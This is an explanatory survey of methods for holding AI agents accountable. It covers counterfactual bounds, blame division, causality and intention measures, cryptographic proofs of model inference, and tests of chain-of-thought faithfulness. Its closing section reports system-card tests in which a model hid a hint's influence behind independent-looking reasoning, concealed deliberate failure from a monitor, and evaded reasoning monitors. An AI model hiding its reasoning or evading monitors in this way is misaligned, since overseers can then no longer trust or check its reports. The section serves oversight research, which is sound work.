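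Suppose the data show only that route A delivers with a probability between 0.85 and 0.95, and route B with a probability between 0.7 and 0.9. After A has failed, the chance that B would have delivered is between 0 and 0.9, even with both assumptions, whereas it was 0 with the exact values of 0.9 for A and 0.8 for B. The range is wider because B may be the better route, in which case stability no longer rules out a delivery.

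The upper bounds are always tight, meaning that some admissible MDP and causal model reach them. The lower bounds are also tight, except when the actual and alternative actions can lead to some of the same states and stability does not force the bound to 0. In that case, the formula subtracts the highest possible probabilities of the other outcomes from 1. There may be no single MDP that reaches all these maxima, so the bound is valid but may be lower than necessary. A further optimisation finds the exact value, but in the experiments it changed at most 4.4% of the lower bounds, and Lally and colleagues recommend the faster formula.

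If the original intervals contain the true MDP with at least 95% probability, the calculated ranges contain the true counterfactual probabilities with at least 95% probability too. This figure accounts only for sampling error. The guarantee also assumes stability and monotonicity, which more data cannot confirm.

Lally and colleagues then search for the fewest action changes that would have raised the expected reward to a chosen target $\lambda$ in every compatible model. The recursion resembles the one for the therapy data, but it uses robust value iteration, which assumes the worst admissible probabilities at each step:

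$$V^*(s,t,k) = \max_{a}\ \min_{\tilde P_t}\Big\{R(s,a) + \sum_{s'} \tilde P_t(s' \mid s,a)\,V^*\big(s',\,t+1,\,k - \mathbf{1}[a \ne a_t]\big)\Big\}$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[a \ne a_t]$ is 1 if the action differs from the actual one and 0 otherwise. When $k$ reaches 0, only the actual actions are allowed. The program calculates the value at the start of the run for $k = 0, 1, 2$ and so on, and stops when the value reaches $\lambda$. For the robot that lost 100, one change is enough to reach a target of 0, but no number of changes would reach 7, because the short route would have led to the stuck state again.

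The guarantee concerns the expected reward, so an individual replay may still end badly. The number of changes may also be higher than necessary, because the program sets a separate range for each transition and the worst case can combine values that no single causal model would produce together. Lally and colleagues describe the result as a robust counterpart to an actual cause. Identifying an actual cause requires knowing the causal model and the exact random inputs. With the inequalities reversed, the program can also find the fewest changes that would have turned a success into a failure.

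One GridWorld run ended in a fire. Changing one action would have kept most of the replays out of the fire, but none would have reached the goal. With two changes, more than 60% would have reached it, even in a model chosen to be as unfavourable as possible. How many actions were to blame therefore depends on which outcome the person asking had in mind. The number of changes found with the Gumbel-max model was often too low to give a guarantee across all compatible models, particularly in GridWorld with reliable moves and in the aircraft problem.

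Lally and colleagues measured how much the bounds on a policy's average counterfactual reward in GridWorld widen when the probabilities are estimated from simulated runs. The true value was 333. Exact probabilities gave bounds of 249 and 387, 10,000 runs gave 183 and 398, and a million runs gave 241 and 389. More data brought the bounds close to the exact ones, but even the exact bounds are 138 apart because the causal model is unknown, and more runs would not close that gap.

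Policies learned from 100,000 runs did nearly as well in the worst case as policies based on the true probabilities. In the aircraft problem, the largest of the four in this comparison, the average worst-case reward was −25 for the learned policy, −11 for the policy based on the true probabilities, and −78 for the Gumbel-max policy. These tests used simulators, which can produce as many runs as a researcher wants. An investigator with records from 73 patients would have much wider intervals and might find no set of changes that guarantees an improvement.

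## Who is responsible for the outcome, and was it intended?

So far, one policy has made every decision, but several programs or people often share control of a machine. Suppose one program picks the delivery robot's route and another decides what the robot does if it gets stuck. The route program picks the short route, and the recovery program forces a way through. Together they earn 4.5 on average, which is 2.5 less than the 7 that the best pair of policies would earn. The route program alone could have gained 1.5 by taking the long route, and the recovery program alone could have gained the full 2.5 by calling for help.

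### Dividing the blame for a loss

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, study how to divide such a loss among cooperating agents. Their model is an MDP in which the next state and the shared reward depend on every agent's action. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total reward under the joint policy $\pi$, and let $\pi^b$ be the policies the agents actually follow. A group of agents $S$ could have gained

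$$\Delta_S = \max_{\pi_S} J(\pi_S, \pi^b_{-S}) - J(\pi^b)$$

by changing its own policies while everyone else kept theirs. The total loss, $\Delta$, is the gain available to all the agents together. A method of attribution gives each agent a blame of at least 0, and Triantafyllou and colleagues consider several properties that people might want it to have:

- Validity: the blame adds up to no more than the loss. Efficiency is stricter and requires it to add up to exactly the loss.
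- Rationality: no group gets more blame than it could have gained by changing its own policies.
- Symmetry: two agents that would add the same amount to every group get the same blame.
- Invariance: an agent that adds nothing to any group gets no blame.
- Contribution monotonicity: an agent's blame depends only on what it adds to each group, and it never falls when these amounts rise.
- Performance monotonicity: if an agent switches to a policy that earns as much or more, and the others change nothing, its blame does not rise.

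The last property matters for incentives, because without it an agent could lower its blame by doing a worse job.

The simplest method, marginal contribution, blames each agent for what it could have gained alone. Max-efficient rationality hands out as much blame as the rationality property allows. The Shapley value works as it did for hidden features, averaging what each agent adds over all possible orders. Triantafyllou and colleagues add a method of their own, average participation. It calls an agent pivotal if the agent can add something to at least one group, and it divides each group's possible gain equally among the pivotal agents in that group. With $n$ agents, the blame of a pivotal agent $i$ is

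$$\beta_i = \frac{1}{2^n-1} \sum_{S \text{ containing } i} \frac{\Delta_S}{\text{number of pivotal agents in } S}.$$

The table applies these methods to the two programs. In the last two columns, the route program has switched to the long route, while the recovery program would still force its way through. Both programs now earn 6, 1 below the best.

| Method | Short route: blame for route and recovery | Total (loss 2.5) | Long route: blame for each program | Total (loss 1) |
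|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | 1.5 and 2.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Max-efficient rationality | Between 0 and 1.5, and the rest | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.75 and 1.75 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Average participation | 0.92 and 1.25 | 2.17 | 0.17 | 0.33 |

On the short route, marginal contribution assigns 4 units of blame for a loss of 2.5, because it counts the same loss against both programs. On the long route, it assigns no blame, because neither program can improve the outcome alone. The short route is worthwhile only if the robot will call for help, and a better plan for getting unstuck is useless to a robot that never gets stuck. The Shapley value accounts for this failure of coordination and splits the loss equally between the two programs.

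### Why no method has every property

The Shapley value is the only method that is efficient, symmetric and contribution-monotonic, but it can assign an agent more blame after the agent improves. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no method combines efficiency, symmetry, invariance and performance monotonicity. Their proof uses two agents that each choose 0, 1 or 2 once. The reward is 0 if both choose 0. It is 2 if both choose 2, or if one chooses 2 and the other 0. The reward is 0.9 for every other combination.

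Suppose both agents choose 0. Either could have raised the reward to 2 alone, so each gets a blame of 1 by symmetry and efficiency. Then suppose the first agent switches to 1, which raises the reward to 0.9. The second agent can no longer improve the reward, whatever the first one does, so it gets no blame by invariance. By efficiency, the first agent is then blamed for the whole remaining loss of 1.1, so switching to a better action has raised its blame from 1 to 1.1.

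Average participation avoids this by giving up efficiency. In the same example, the first agent's blame falls from 1 to about 0.73. But the guarantee that better performance won't raise an agent's blame holds only if the same agents remain pivotal. The method also leaves part of the loss unexplained, especially when many agents have to change together.

The experiments show both effects. In one, an agent steers across a grid and a second agent can override it at a penalty. The second agent plans with a model of the first, which may be wrong. Average participation and marginal contribution assigned the second agent the least blame when its model was correct, but the Shapley value did not. In the other experiment, success required enough of the four agents to choose the same action, and none did. When at least two agents would have had to change for the group to succeed, marginal contribution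 and max-efficient rationality assigned no blame. Total blame under average participation fell as the required number rose, while the Shapley value always assigned blame for the whole loss.

### When the agents' policies are only roughly known

An investigator usually has to estimate from records what each agent would have done. Suppose the recovery program actually calls for help with probability 0.2, and the route program takes the short route. The loss is 2, and the Shapley value assigns 0.5 to the route program and 1.5 to the recovery program. If the investigator's best estimate of that probability is 0.1, the total blame is 2.25, which is more than the loss.

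Triantafyllou and colleagues propose that no agent may receive more blame than it would if its policy were known. They name this rule after the jurist William Blackstone, who held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. To follow it, the investigator gives each agent the lowest blame it would have under any plausible set of policies. If the investigator knows only that the probability of calling for help is between 0 and 0.4, the two programs receive blame of 0.25 and 1.25.

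The cautious calculation leaves 0.5 of the loss unassigned, and in the experiments the unassigned part grew with the uncertainty. Marginal contribution and max-efficient rationality soon assigned no blame. Average participation stayed closest to the blame it would have assigned with full knowledge, but it assigned less than the Shapley value. Triantafyllou and colleagues warn that assigning too little blame also does harm, because it weakens the incentive to improve. The cautious calculation also took about 92 seconds for the four agents, compared with 2 seconds when their policies were known.

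All these methods assign responsibility based only on results. In an example from the same paper, two cars collide at a crossing. One driver ignored a stop sign but could not have prevented the crash, while the other could probably have prevented it by breaking the speed limit. These methods assign more blame to the second driver, although the first one broke the law. Triantafyllou and colleagues accept this objection and present their methods as a complement to judgements about rules and duties.

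### Which actions caused this accident

A share of the average loss does not identify what went wrong in a particular run. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) analyzes single runs in a model where several agents act at once and each receives only its own observations. Each agent's information state holds whatever its policy uses to choose the next action. The paper uses a structural causal model to replay a run with different actions. In its experiments, this is the Gumbel-max model.

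The simplest definition of a cause is the but-for test from law. A set of actions is a cause if changing all of them would have prevented the outcome and changing only some of them would not. This test can give the wrong answer when agents react to each other. Suppose an assassin poisons a victim's water at the first opportunity, and would have done so at the second if the water had still been clean. Preventing the death requires changing both decisions, so under the test, poisoning the water the first time and leaving it alone the second time are both causes, even though leaving it alone killed nobody.

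The latest version of the Halpern–Pearl definition handles this case by allowing a contingency only if the other actions keep their actual values. With the second decision held at "leave it alone", the first poisoning is a cause by itself.

This version gives a strange result in another case. A bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's water. The assassin sees this and poisons the wine instead. With the assassin's action held fixed, putting the antidote in the wine would have saved the victim, so the definition makes the bodyguard's choice a cause of the death. But if the bodyguard had put the antidote in the wine, the assassin would have poisoned the water, so the bodyguard could not have prevented the death.

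Triantafyllou and colleagues combine the two definitions. They start with a but-for set and compare the actual run with the altered one. An action in the set is part of the cause if the agent has the same information in both runs when it acts, and otherwise it belongs to the contingency. For the water, only the first poisoning is a cause, because the assassin would have known by the second opportunity that the water was clean. For the wine, the assassin's action is a but-for cause by itself, and the bodyguard's action is no longer a cause.

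Suppose the delivery robot took the short route, got stuck, and damaged itself forcing its way through. Either taking the long route or calling for help would have prevented the damage, so each program's action is a cause by itself. Under Chockler and Halpern's definition, both programs have a degree of responsibility of 1.

When agents act repeatedly, that measure can wrongly assign less responsibility to a more determined agent. An assassin who would try only once has a responsibility of 1 for the death, but one who would try again has only 1/2, because two decisions have to change to prevent it. Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore exclude an agent's own actions in the contingency when they measure the size of the change, which gives both assassins a score of 1. They also average over all the causes instead of using only the one that gives the highest score. With equal weights, each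 of the robot's programs is then responsible for half of the damage.

### How often the definitions disagree

Triantafyllou and colleagues compared the definitions on a card game in which two teams of two players bid for prizes. They examined 50 games for each of five sizes, from four to eight cards per player, to find which actions had kept one team from winning. In most of the six-card games, where that team takes 12 actions in total, the Halpern–Pearl definition counted as causes at least two actions that the new definition treats as contingencies, and the but-for test counted at least three. Correcting the causes changed the players' combined responsibility by as much as 50% to 112%, depending on the measure.

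These figures show how much the definition matters, but not which definition is right. The corrections follow two principles that Triantafyllou and colleagues derived from the poisoning examples, so a reader with different intuitions about the bodyguard may reject those principles. The new definition also leaves the choice of weights open. In one five-card game that ended in a draw, the program found 19 ways the team could have won. As the measure took more of these into account, most of the responsibility moved from one player to the other.

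The program finds causes by trying every alternative combination of actions, up to a limit of four actions in these tests. It also requires the investigator to know every agent's policy and the random inputs behind the run.

### Foreseen and intended outcomes

The assassin's intent is evident because he would have poisoned whichever drink did not contain the antidote. An agent that intends an outcome, rather than merely foreseeing it, adapts its actions to bring it about.

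*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) defines blameworthiness and intention relative to what the agent believes and wants. The agent's beliefs are a probability distribution over causal models and their unobserved inputs, and its wants are a utility for each possible outcome.

Blameworthiness depends on how much more likely the action $a$ made the outcome $\varphi$ than an alternative $a'$ would have done, and on what the alternative would have cost:

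$$db_N(a,a',\varphi) = \max\big(0,\ P(\varphi \text{ if } a) - P(\varphi \text{ if } a')\big) \times \frac{N - \max(c(a') - c(a),\,0)}{N}$$

Here $c$ is the expected cost of an action, and $N$ is a number larger than any of these costs. The degree of blameworthiness is the highest value over all alternatives. Suppose a robot that calls for help when stuck has a 0.1 probability of getting stuck on the short route and 0 on the long route, which has an added cost of 4 for the extra time. If the robot takes the short route and $N = 20$, its blameworthiness for getting stuck is $0.1 \times 16/20 = 0.08$. With $N = 5$ it is 0.02, because a smaller $N$ makes the cost of the alternative a better excuse. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner regard the right size of $N$ as partly subjective.

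The calculation uses the probabilities from before the action, so the robot is equally blameworthy whether it delivers or gets stuck. It also assesses blame for one outcome at a time. In one of their examples, six people will die if an agent does nothing. Pulling a lever would not save the first five but would cut the sixth person's risk of death to 0.2. An agent who does nothing is therefore blameworthy for the sixth death, but not for the other five. Someone who did not believe an action could affect the outcome usually escapes blame too, if that belief was reasonable.

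Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would not have taken the action had the action made no difference to that outcome. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner assume that the agent maximizes expected utility, so one can work out what it would have done instead. Two versions of the trolley problem illustrate the test. In the first, someone diverts a runaway trolley from five people onto a side track, where it kills one man. They would have diverted it even if it had not hit the man, so they did not intend to hit him. In the second, the side track loops back towards the five, and only the man's body stops the trolley. They would have had no reason to divert it if doing so made no difference to whether it hit the man, so they intended to hit him. People typically judge the second action less permissible.

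The same test works for the robot. If the short route had no effect on whether the robot got stuck, the robot would have even more reason to take it, so it does not intend to get stuck. If the short route saved no time, the long route would be worth 10 and the short one still 7, so the robot would take the long one. It therefore intends to save time by choosing the short route over the long one. Both conclusions require knowing the robot's rewards, and a policy copied from human drivers may have no written record of them.

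### How close a policy comes to causing the event

Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, do without the agent's rewards. They need only its policy and an MDP of its surroundings, and they compare the policy with the best and worst ones for bringing about a particular event. The intention-quotient in state $s$ is

$$\rho_\pi(s) = \frac{P_\pi(s) - P_{\min}(s)}{P_{\max}(s) - P_{\min}(s)}$$

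where $P_\pi(s)$ is the probability that the event happens under the agent's policy, and $P_{\max}(s)$ and $P_{\min}(s)$ are the highest and lowest probabilities that any policy could achieve. An investigator can exclude unrealistic policies from the comparison, such as a car that never moves.

Depending on its policy, the robot at the junction gets stuck with a probability between 0 and 0.1. It takes the short route, which reaches 0.1, so its quotient for getting stuck is 1, the highest possible. Its quotient for delivering the parcel is 0, because taking the short route and then calling for help delivers with probability 0.9, the lowest of any policy, while the long route always delivers. Taken alone, these quotients suggest that the robot is trying to get stuck and trying not to deliver.

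Cano Córdoba and colleagues avoid this conclusion by also measuring the scope of agency, $P_{\max} - P_{\min}$, which is the agent's influence over the event. Over a whole run, they average the scope across the states and weight each state's quotient by its scope, so states where the agent has little influence count less. They claim evidence of intention only if both averages are high, and evidence against it only if the scope is high and the quotient is low. In their case study, a high scope is at least 0.5, a high quotient is at least 0.75, and a low quotient is at most 0.25. The scope at the junction is only 0.1, so the robot's choice there is not evidence for or against intention.

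If the evidence is insufficient, the program examines similar scenarios in which the agent would have had more influence. An expert can propose them, or the program can vary features the expert considers relevant, such as speed or road conditions. Suppose ice would raise the risk of getting stuck to 0.6, 0.8 or 0.9. The robot takes the long route whenever the risk is above about 0.13, so its quotient in these three scenarios is 0. Counting only the junction, the average scope over all four scenarios is 0.6 and the average quotient is 0.25, which is evidence that the robot did not intend to get stuck.

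This answer depends on the robot noticing the ice. If its ice sensor were broken, it would take the short route in all four scenarios and have an average quotient of 1. That score would count as evidence of intention, although the robot's designers were at most negligent. Cano Córdoba and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no access to the agent's beliefs, and partly for this reason they claim only incomplete evidence of intention.

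### A car that hits a pedestrian

In the case study, a car whose view was blocked by a parked truck hits a pedestrian at a crossing on a slippery road. The Markov decision process (MDP) has about 120,000 states. Cano Córdoba and colleagues exclude policies that stop the car when no pedestrian is within 15 metres. On the run that ended in the collision, the car's quotient was 0.73 but its scope was only 0.18, so the analysis reached no verdict.

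The program then added scenarios five at a time, varying where and how slippery the road was, how careful the pedestrian was, and whether the truck was there. With 21 scenarios, including the original one, the average quotient over five repetitions was 0.84 and the scope was 0.50. The researchers take this as evidence that the car intended the collision. The analysis took a little over five minutes on an ordinary computer.

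They also compared this policy with two others in the same situation. The first policy's figures differ slightly from the averages over five repetitions.

| Policy | Scenarios examined | Intention-quotient | Scope of agency | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | Evidence of intention |
| Second | 100 | 0.53 | 0.64 | Not enough evidence |
| Third | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | Evidence against intention |

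The car had so little influence in the original run that nobody could have confidently told the three policies apart. A single scenario with a larger scope was enough to separate them clearly. Using such scenarios seems the most useful part of the method, because it shows how a policy behaves when its choice matters.

The verdicts themselves are harder to assess because the paper gives no independent account of what each policy was designed to do. The program also stops once the averages cross the thresholds, so further scenarios might change the result in a borderline case. Here, samples of 100 scenarios per policy gave the same overall result. An investigator would have to translate a neural network into a policy for the MDP, at least for the relevant states, before applying the method to it. Cano Córdoba's doctoral thesis, *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), again proposes the two measures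 for investigating harm after the event.

### Inferring goals from behaviour

The quotient tests one event that the investigator has already named. Inverse reinforcement learning is more ambitious and tries to infer all of an agent's goals from its actions. It assumes that the agent maximizes an unknown reward and searches for the reward that best explains the agent's behaviour. Cano Córdoba and colleagues suggest it as a possible first step for agents whose policies cannot be inspected.

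Many rewards explain the same behaviour. A robot that takes the short route and calls for help when stuck could be losing any amount below 30, such as 5 or 20, each time it needs help. Its reward could also be zero for everything, in which case every policy is optimal. Even the sign of a reward can be impossible to determine. Suppose the robot earned 5 for getting stuck and then lost an extra 5 whatever it did next. The short route would still be worth 7 and the robot would behave as before, so its behaviour can't show whether it is rewarded for getting stuck.

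Watching the robot in more situations narrows some of these possibilities. If it takes the short route when the risk of getting stuck is 0.12 and the long route when the risk is 0.15, and the rewards for delivery are known, then the penalty for calling for help must be between about 17 and 23. But this calculation assumes that the robot weighs risks correctly. A robot that doubles every risk and has a penalty of only 5 would switch routes at exactly the same point as one that weighs risks correctly and has a penalty of 20. Further observations at junctions of this kind therefore could not show whether a robot overestimates risk or has a larger penalty for calling for help.

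Armstrong and Mindermann argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that an investigator cannot settle the matter by choosing the simplest explanation. One difficulty is that some very simple explanations are useless. For example, one could claim that the robot is perfectly rational and receives a reward of 1 whenever it does what its program selects and 0 otherwise. This explanation fits everything the robot will ever do and is barely longer than the program itself, but it doesn't show whether avoiding the accident was one of the robot's goals.

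The assumption about rationality therefore has to come from somewhere other than the behaviour. For the delivery robot, it could come from the design records, if the designers wrote down the rewards and the method that computes the policy. An investigator who has these records can apply Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test directly. An investigator who has only a record of the robot's actions can show that it behaved like a robot that intended the outcome, but a robot with a faulty sensor might have behaved the same way.

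## Does the account given match what produced the action?

Design records can show what the delivery robot's designers wanted, but they explain its actions only if the robot was running that design. Suppose the operator publishes a policy that calls for help when the robot is stuck, along with a certificate that the short route is worth 7. If the robot was running older software that makes it force its way through, the certificate is still valid but applies to a policy the robot wasn't using. An outsider needs evidence that links the published account to the program that acted.

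Publishing source code does not prove that the code produced a particular decision. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, point out that people can still wonder whether the disclosed rule decided their own case. Some US jurisdictions, for example, ran updated, uncertified software on voting systems instead of the certified version. Kroll and colleagues want systems to have procedural regularity, meaning that they apply an announced set of rules consistently in every decision.

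### Committing to a policy in advance

The main tool is the cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. The operator calculates a short string from the policy file and a random key, then publishes the string. Nobody can feasibly find a different policy and key that give the same string, so the operator can't swap the policy later. The string also reveals nothing about the policy. The random key is essential when there are few possibilities, because without it anyone could calculate the strings for "short route" and "long route" and see which one the operator had published.

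The operator can then prove how the robot made each decision:

1. Before the robot starts work, the operator publishes a commitment $A$ to the policy.
2. For each decision, the operator publishes a commitment $B$ to the inputs and a commitment $C$ to the action.
3. The operator adds a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else.
4. If someone challenges the decision, a court can order the operator to open the commitments.

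The statement in the third step is that there are a policy $\pi$, inputs $x$, an action $a$ and keys $r_A, r_B, r_C$ such that

$$A = \text{Com}(\pi, r_A), \quad B = \text{Com}(x, r_B), \quad C = \text{Com}(a, r_C) \quad \text{and} \quad \pi(x) = a.$$

Without the proof, the operator could commit to nonsense or refuse to hand over the keys. A court would then know that the operator had misbehaved, but not what the policy had been. The proof lets anyone check each decision immediately, and using the same $A$ throughout shows that the policy did not change.

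A proof can also cover what the policy would do with other inputs. Kroll and colleagues give the example of a proof that a credit score would be the same if the applicant's gender were reversed. The robot's operator could prove that the committed policy calls for help in the stuck state. The short route's value of 7 depends on this fact, and no one could learn it from a log of decisions at the junction.

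If a policy chooses at random, the program must also calculate all its random numbers from a recorded starting value, called a seed, so that anyone who has the seed can repeat the decision. For example, a policy that takes the short route with probability 0.4 might do so whenever its random number is below 0.4. If the seed produces 0.27, the policy has to take the short route, and a proof can confirm this.

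A dishonest operator could try many random seeds and keep the one that gives the preferred result. Kroll and colleagues recommend making the seed by combining a value the operator committed to in advance, a value from an outside party and a fixed identifier for the decision. The order of decisions may also have to be fixed, or the operator could choose which case gets which random number. Their main case study is the lottery for 50,000 US immigrant visas a year. Its software appears to take random numbers from the computer's operating system, so nobody can repeat a draw to check it. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* applies commitments and zero-knowledge proofs to surveillance, so that judges, police and companies can show that their actions are consistent while keeping investigations secret.

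### Proving what a neural network computed

In principle, these proofs work for any program, but a large neural network performs billions of multiplications for each output. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes three building blocks that make such proofs possible. Commitments fix the network's weights and intermediate values. Lookup arguments handle functions that are awkward to write as equations, by showing that each input appears with its output in an agreed table. The sumcheck protocol handles long sums, which make up most of a network's computation.

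A sum of four numbers is enough to show how sumcheck works. Suppose a server claims that $3 + 1 + 4 + 2 = 10$. The formula $g(x,y) = 3 + x - 2y$ gives these four numbers when $x$ and $y$ are each 0 or 1. The checker can test the total in two rounds:

1. The server adds up the terms for both values of $y$ and sends the result, $4 + 2x$. The checker confirms that its values at $x = 0$ and $x = 1$, which are 4 and 6, add up to 10. The checker then picks a random number, say $x = 5$, where the result is 14.
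2. The server now has to show that $g(5,0) + g(5,1) = 14$. It sends $8 - 2y$, and the checker confirms that 8 and 6 add up to 14. The checker picks another random number, say $y = 3$, where the result is 2.

Finally, the checker uses the commitment to confirm that $g(5,3)$ is 2. A server that claimed a total of 11 would have to send a different line in the first round, such as $4 + 3x$. This line meets the true one only at $x = 0$. At $x = 5$, the server would have to justify a total of 19, when the true total is 14, so it would have to send another false line in the next round.

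In practice, the random numbers come from a set so large that a server with a false answer has almost no chance of passing the check by luck. A sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds. The server still has to process every term, so making a proof takes far longer than checking it. Real systems usually calculate the random numbers from the server's earlier messages, which lets anyone check the proof later without contacting the server.

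The arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime number, which can make false equations look true. For example, if the prime is 7, $3 \times 5$ equals 1. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that proves the output of language models. The system uses a prime of about 2 billion and proves that every quantity stays within limits that rule out such errors.

Ordinary language models also use rounded decimal arithmetic, whose results can change with the order of the calculations. One changed token can change all the text that follows. Sable therefore proves the output of a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. On one standard set of texts, this version's most likely next token matched the original's at 86.3% of positions. The proof does not apply to the original model, so a provider has to serve the whole-number version.

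### How long the proofs take

The table gives results for four systems. The zkLLM figures come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the second row from *ZKTorch* (2025), and the DeepProve figures from Xia and colleagues. The hardware and the amount of text differ, so the times are only roughly comparable.

| System | Model and number of parameters | Time to make the proof | Time to check it |
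|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion | 388 seconds for one pass through the model | 2.4 seconds |
| ZKTorch | GPT-2, 117 million | 599 seconds | 12 seconds |
| DeepProve | GPT-2, 124 million, and Gemma 3, 270 million | 0.34 to 0.94 seconds per token | 1 to 3.7 seconds |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 19 seconds |

*zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports proving one GPT-2 output in about 22 seconds on an ordinary processor, about 185 times faster than an earlier general-purpose system.

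zkLLM takes about 0.4 seconds per token to prove the output of a 13-billion-parameter model, if its proving time is spread over the 2,048 tokens it processes in one pass. *DiFR* (2025) cites a calculation that proving a 2,000-token answer from the same model with zkLLM would take 18 days, but this assumes a separate proof for every token. Newer systems prove the whole answer at once, after the model has written it.

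A Sable proof still takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. Solberg puts the cost at 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens, and the proof is about 135 megabytes. Each proof also reveals some information about the computation, and roughly 20,000 proofs would be enough to leak a model's secret weights, so Solberg recommends Sable for models with public weights.

Solberg compares Sable with Anthropic's FlashProve, which, unlike Sable, hides the weights. FlashProve covers a model with 400.7 billion parameters, about 16 billion of which are used for each token, and processes about 111 tokens per second on one graphics processor. However, each proof checks only one token by default, and FlashProve does not check random sampling. Sable checks every token, the sampling and the rule for ending the answer. The recipient of a proof therefore needs to know exactly what it proves.

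Other methods are faster, but some give less certainty. The 2026 paper that tested zkLLM proposes opening only the values along a path through the network. This takes about 12 milliseconds to check but relies on assumptions beyond cryptography. *NanoZK* (2026) keeps full proofs but makes one per layer, so that many processors can work at once. Trusted hardware can also attest to which program ran, but the outsider has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

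### What such a proof leaves open

A proof that the committed policy turned these inputs into this action does not show that the inputs were true. If the robot's camera showed a blocked route as clear, the operator can still prove that the policy responded correctly to the false reading. The proof also doesn't cover what happens after the policy outputs a command, which someone could have overridden remotely before it reached the motors. A dishonest operator could also leave awkward decisions out of the log.

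The proof also does not show that the policy was good. An operator could commit to a policy under which the system forces its way through when stuck, and still prove that every decision followed that policy. Kroll and colleagues make the same point about verified software, which may match its specification perfectly even if the specification is unlawful or unwise.

A proof that a network with 32 billion parameters produced an output does not explain why it did. But the proof can make an explanation from another method more useful by showing that the network analyzed is the one that acted. For example, a proof that certain input features force a network's action explains a robot's choice only if the robot was running that network.

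### Testing whether a stated reason was at work

Many newer agents use a language model to choose their actions, and the model writes out reasons, called a chain of thought, before it acts. Suppose the robot's model writes that it will take the short route because the floor is dry. A proof could show that the model wrote this sentence and chose the short route, but the state of the floor may have had no effect on the choice.

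Researchers test whether an account matches what produced an action by changing a possible influence and seeing whether the action and the account change together. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) records a model's answers to multiple-choice questions, then asks each question again with an added sentence saying that a Stanford professor prefers a different answer, chosen at random. If the model switches to the professor's answer, the hint probably influenced it, and its written reasoning should reflect that influence.

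Counting mentions of the professor can be misleading. A model may mention the hint only after it has finished its answer, to compare that answer with the professor's, and the paper argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. The experiments used three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to the largest models.

*Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which researchers edited a model's reasoning by cutting it short, inserting mistakes or rewording it. If the answer stays the same after someone deletes half the reasoning, the model did not need that half to reach it. Faithfulness varied with the model and the task. In one comparison, models trained to reason were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, but the researchers tried only one kind of hint.

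Because language models choose tokens at random, a single changed answer may be a coincidence. Suppose the robot takes the short route in 50 of 100 runs, and in 80 of 100 when someone adds a note that the manager prefers it. Ignoring sampling error, the note made the difference in at least 30 of the 80 runs, and in at most 50, because the robot would have taken the short route in half of the 100 runs anyway. If only 20 of the 80 explanations mention the note, then the explanations for at least 10 of the runs it influenced leave it out. These figures are evidence of how often the model omits a real influence, but they don't show whether the note made the difference on a particular run.

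### What OpenAI reported about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains many such tests of Astra, which the company released in September 2026. A second model, the monitor, answers questions about what Astra did, such as whether an added hint influenced its answer. The monitor may see only Astra's written reasoning, only its actions, or both. Researchers compare the monitor's answers with labels from a separate grader.

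When the monitor was given only the written reasoning, it did worse with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Most of the difference came from Astra writing less, and sometimes almost nothing. On most tests, the gap narrowed when the researchers compared reasoning of similar length.

A difference remained on two tests. One test added a patient's opinion to health questions as the influence. The opinion shifted Astra's answers on average, but the reasoning gave what OpenAI calls "an independent-looking rationale". Astra's final answers cited the opinion more often than Sol's did, so a reader of the answers would have learned something the reasoning left out.

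The next table shows how well each model can control its written reasoning or work without it. OpenAI ran the first and last tests, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran the other two.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens that followed an instruction about its style or content | 60.9% | 16.1% |
| Reasoning that followed such an instruction, in AISI's test | 93% | 48% |
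| Length of mathematics problem solved half the time without written reasoning | 30.9 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| Questions on which a monitor detected deliberate failure, after the model was told to hide it | Below 11% | Nearly 100% |

In one example, OpenAI told Astra to reason about anything except the question. Astra's written reasoning described a sunlit desk and a mug and had no visible connection with its answer, which was correct. AISI warns that Astra may have seen some of the mathematics problems during training, which would make the 30.9-minute figure too high.

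In another test, Astra was instructed to attack a decoy storage system. A monitor that read only Astra's reasoning detected every successful attack. When a message mentioned this monitor, its detection rate fell substantially, even when Astra was not told to hide anything, and Astra wrote no reasoning for some attacks. A monitor that also saw the actions still detected every successful attack.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that models like Astra could evade monitors of their reasoning under adversarial conditions. It adds that most of the evidence comes from tests in which researchers told Astra to evade the monitors. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text. When a task was too hard to solve without written reasoning, a monitor that saw everything always detected what Astra was doing.

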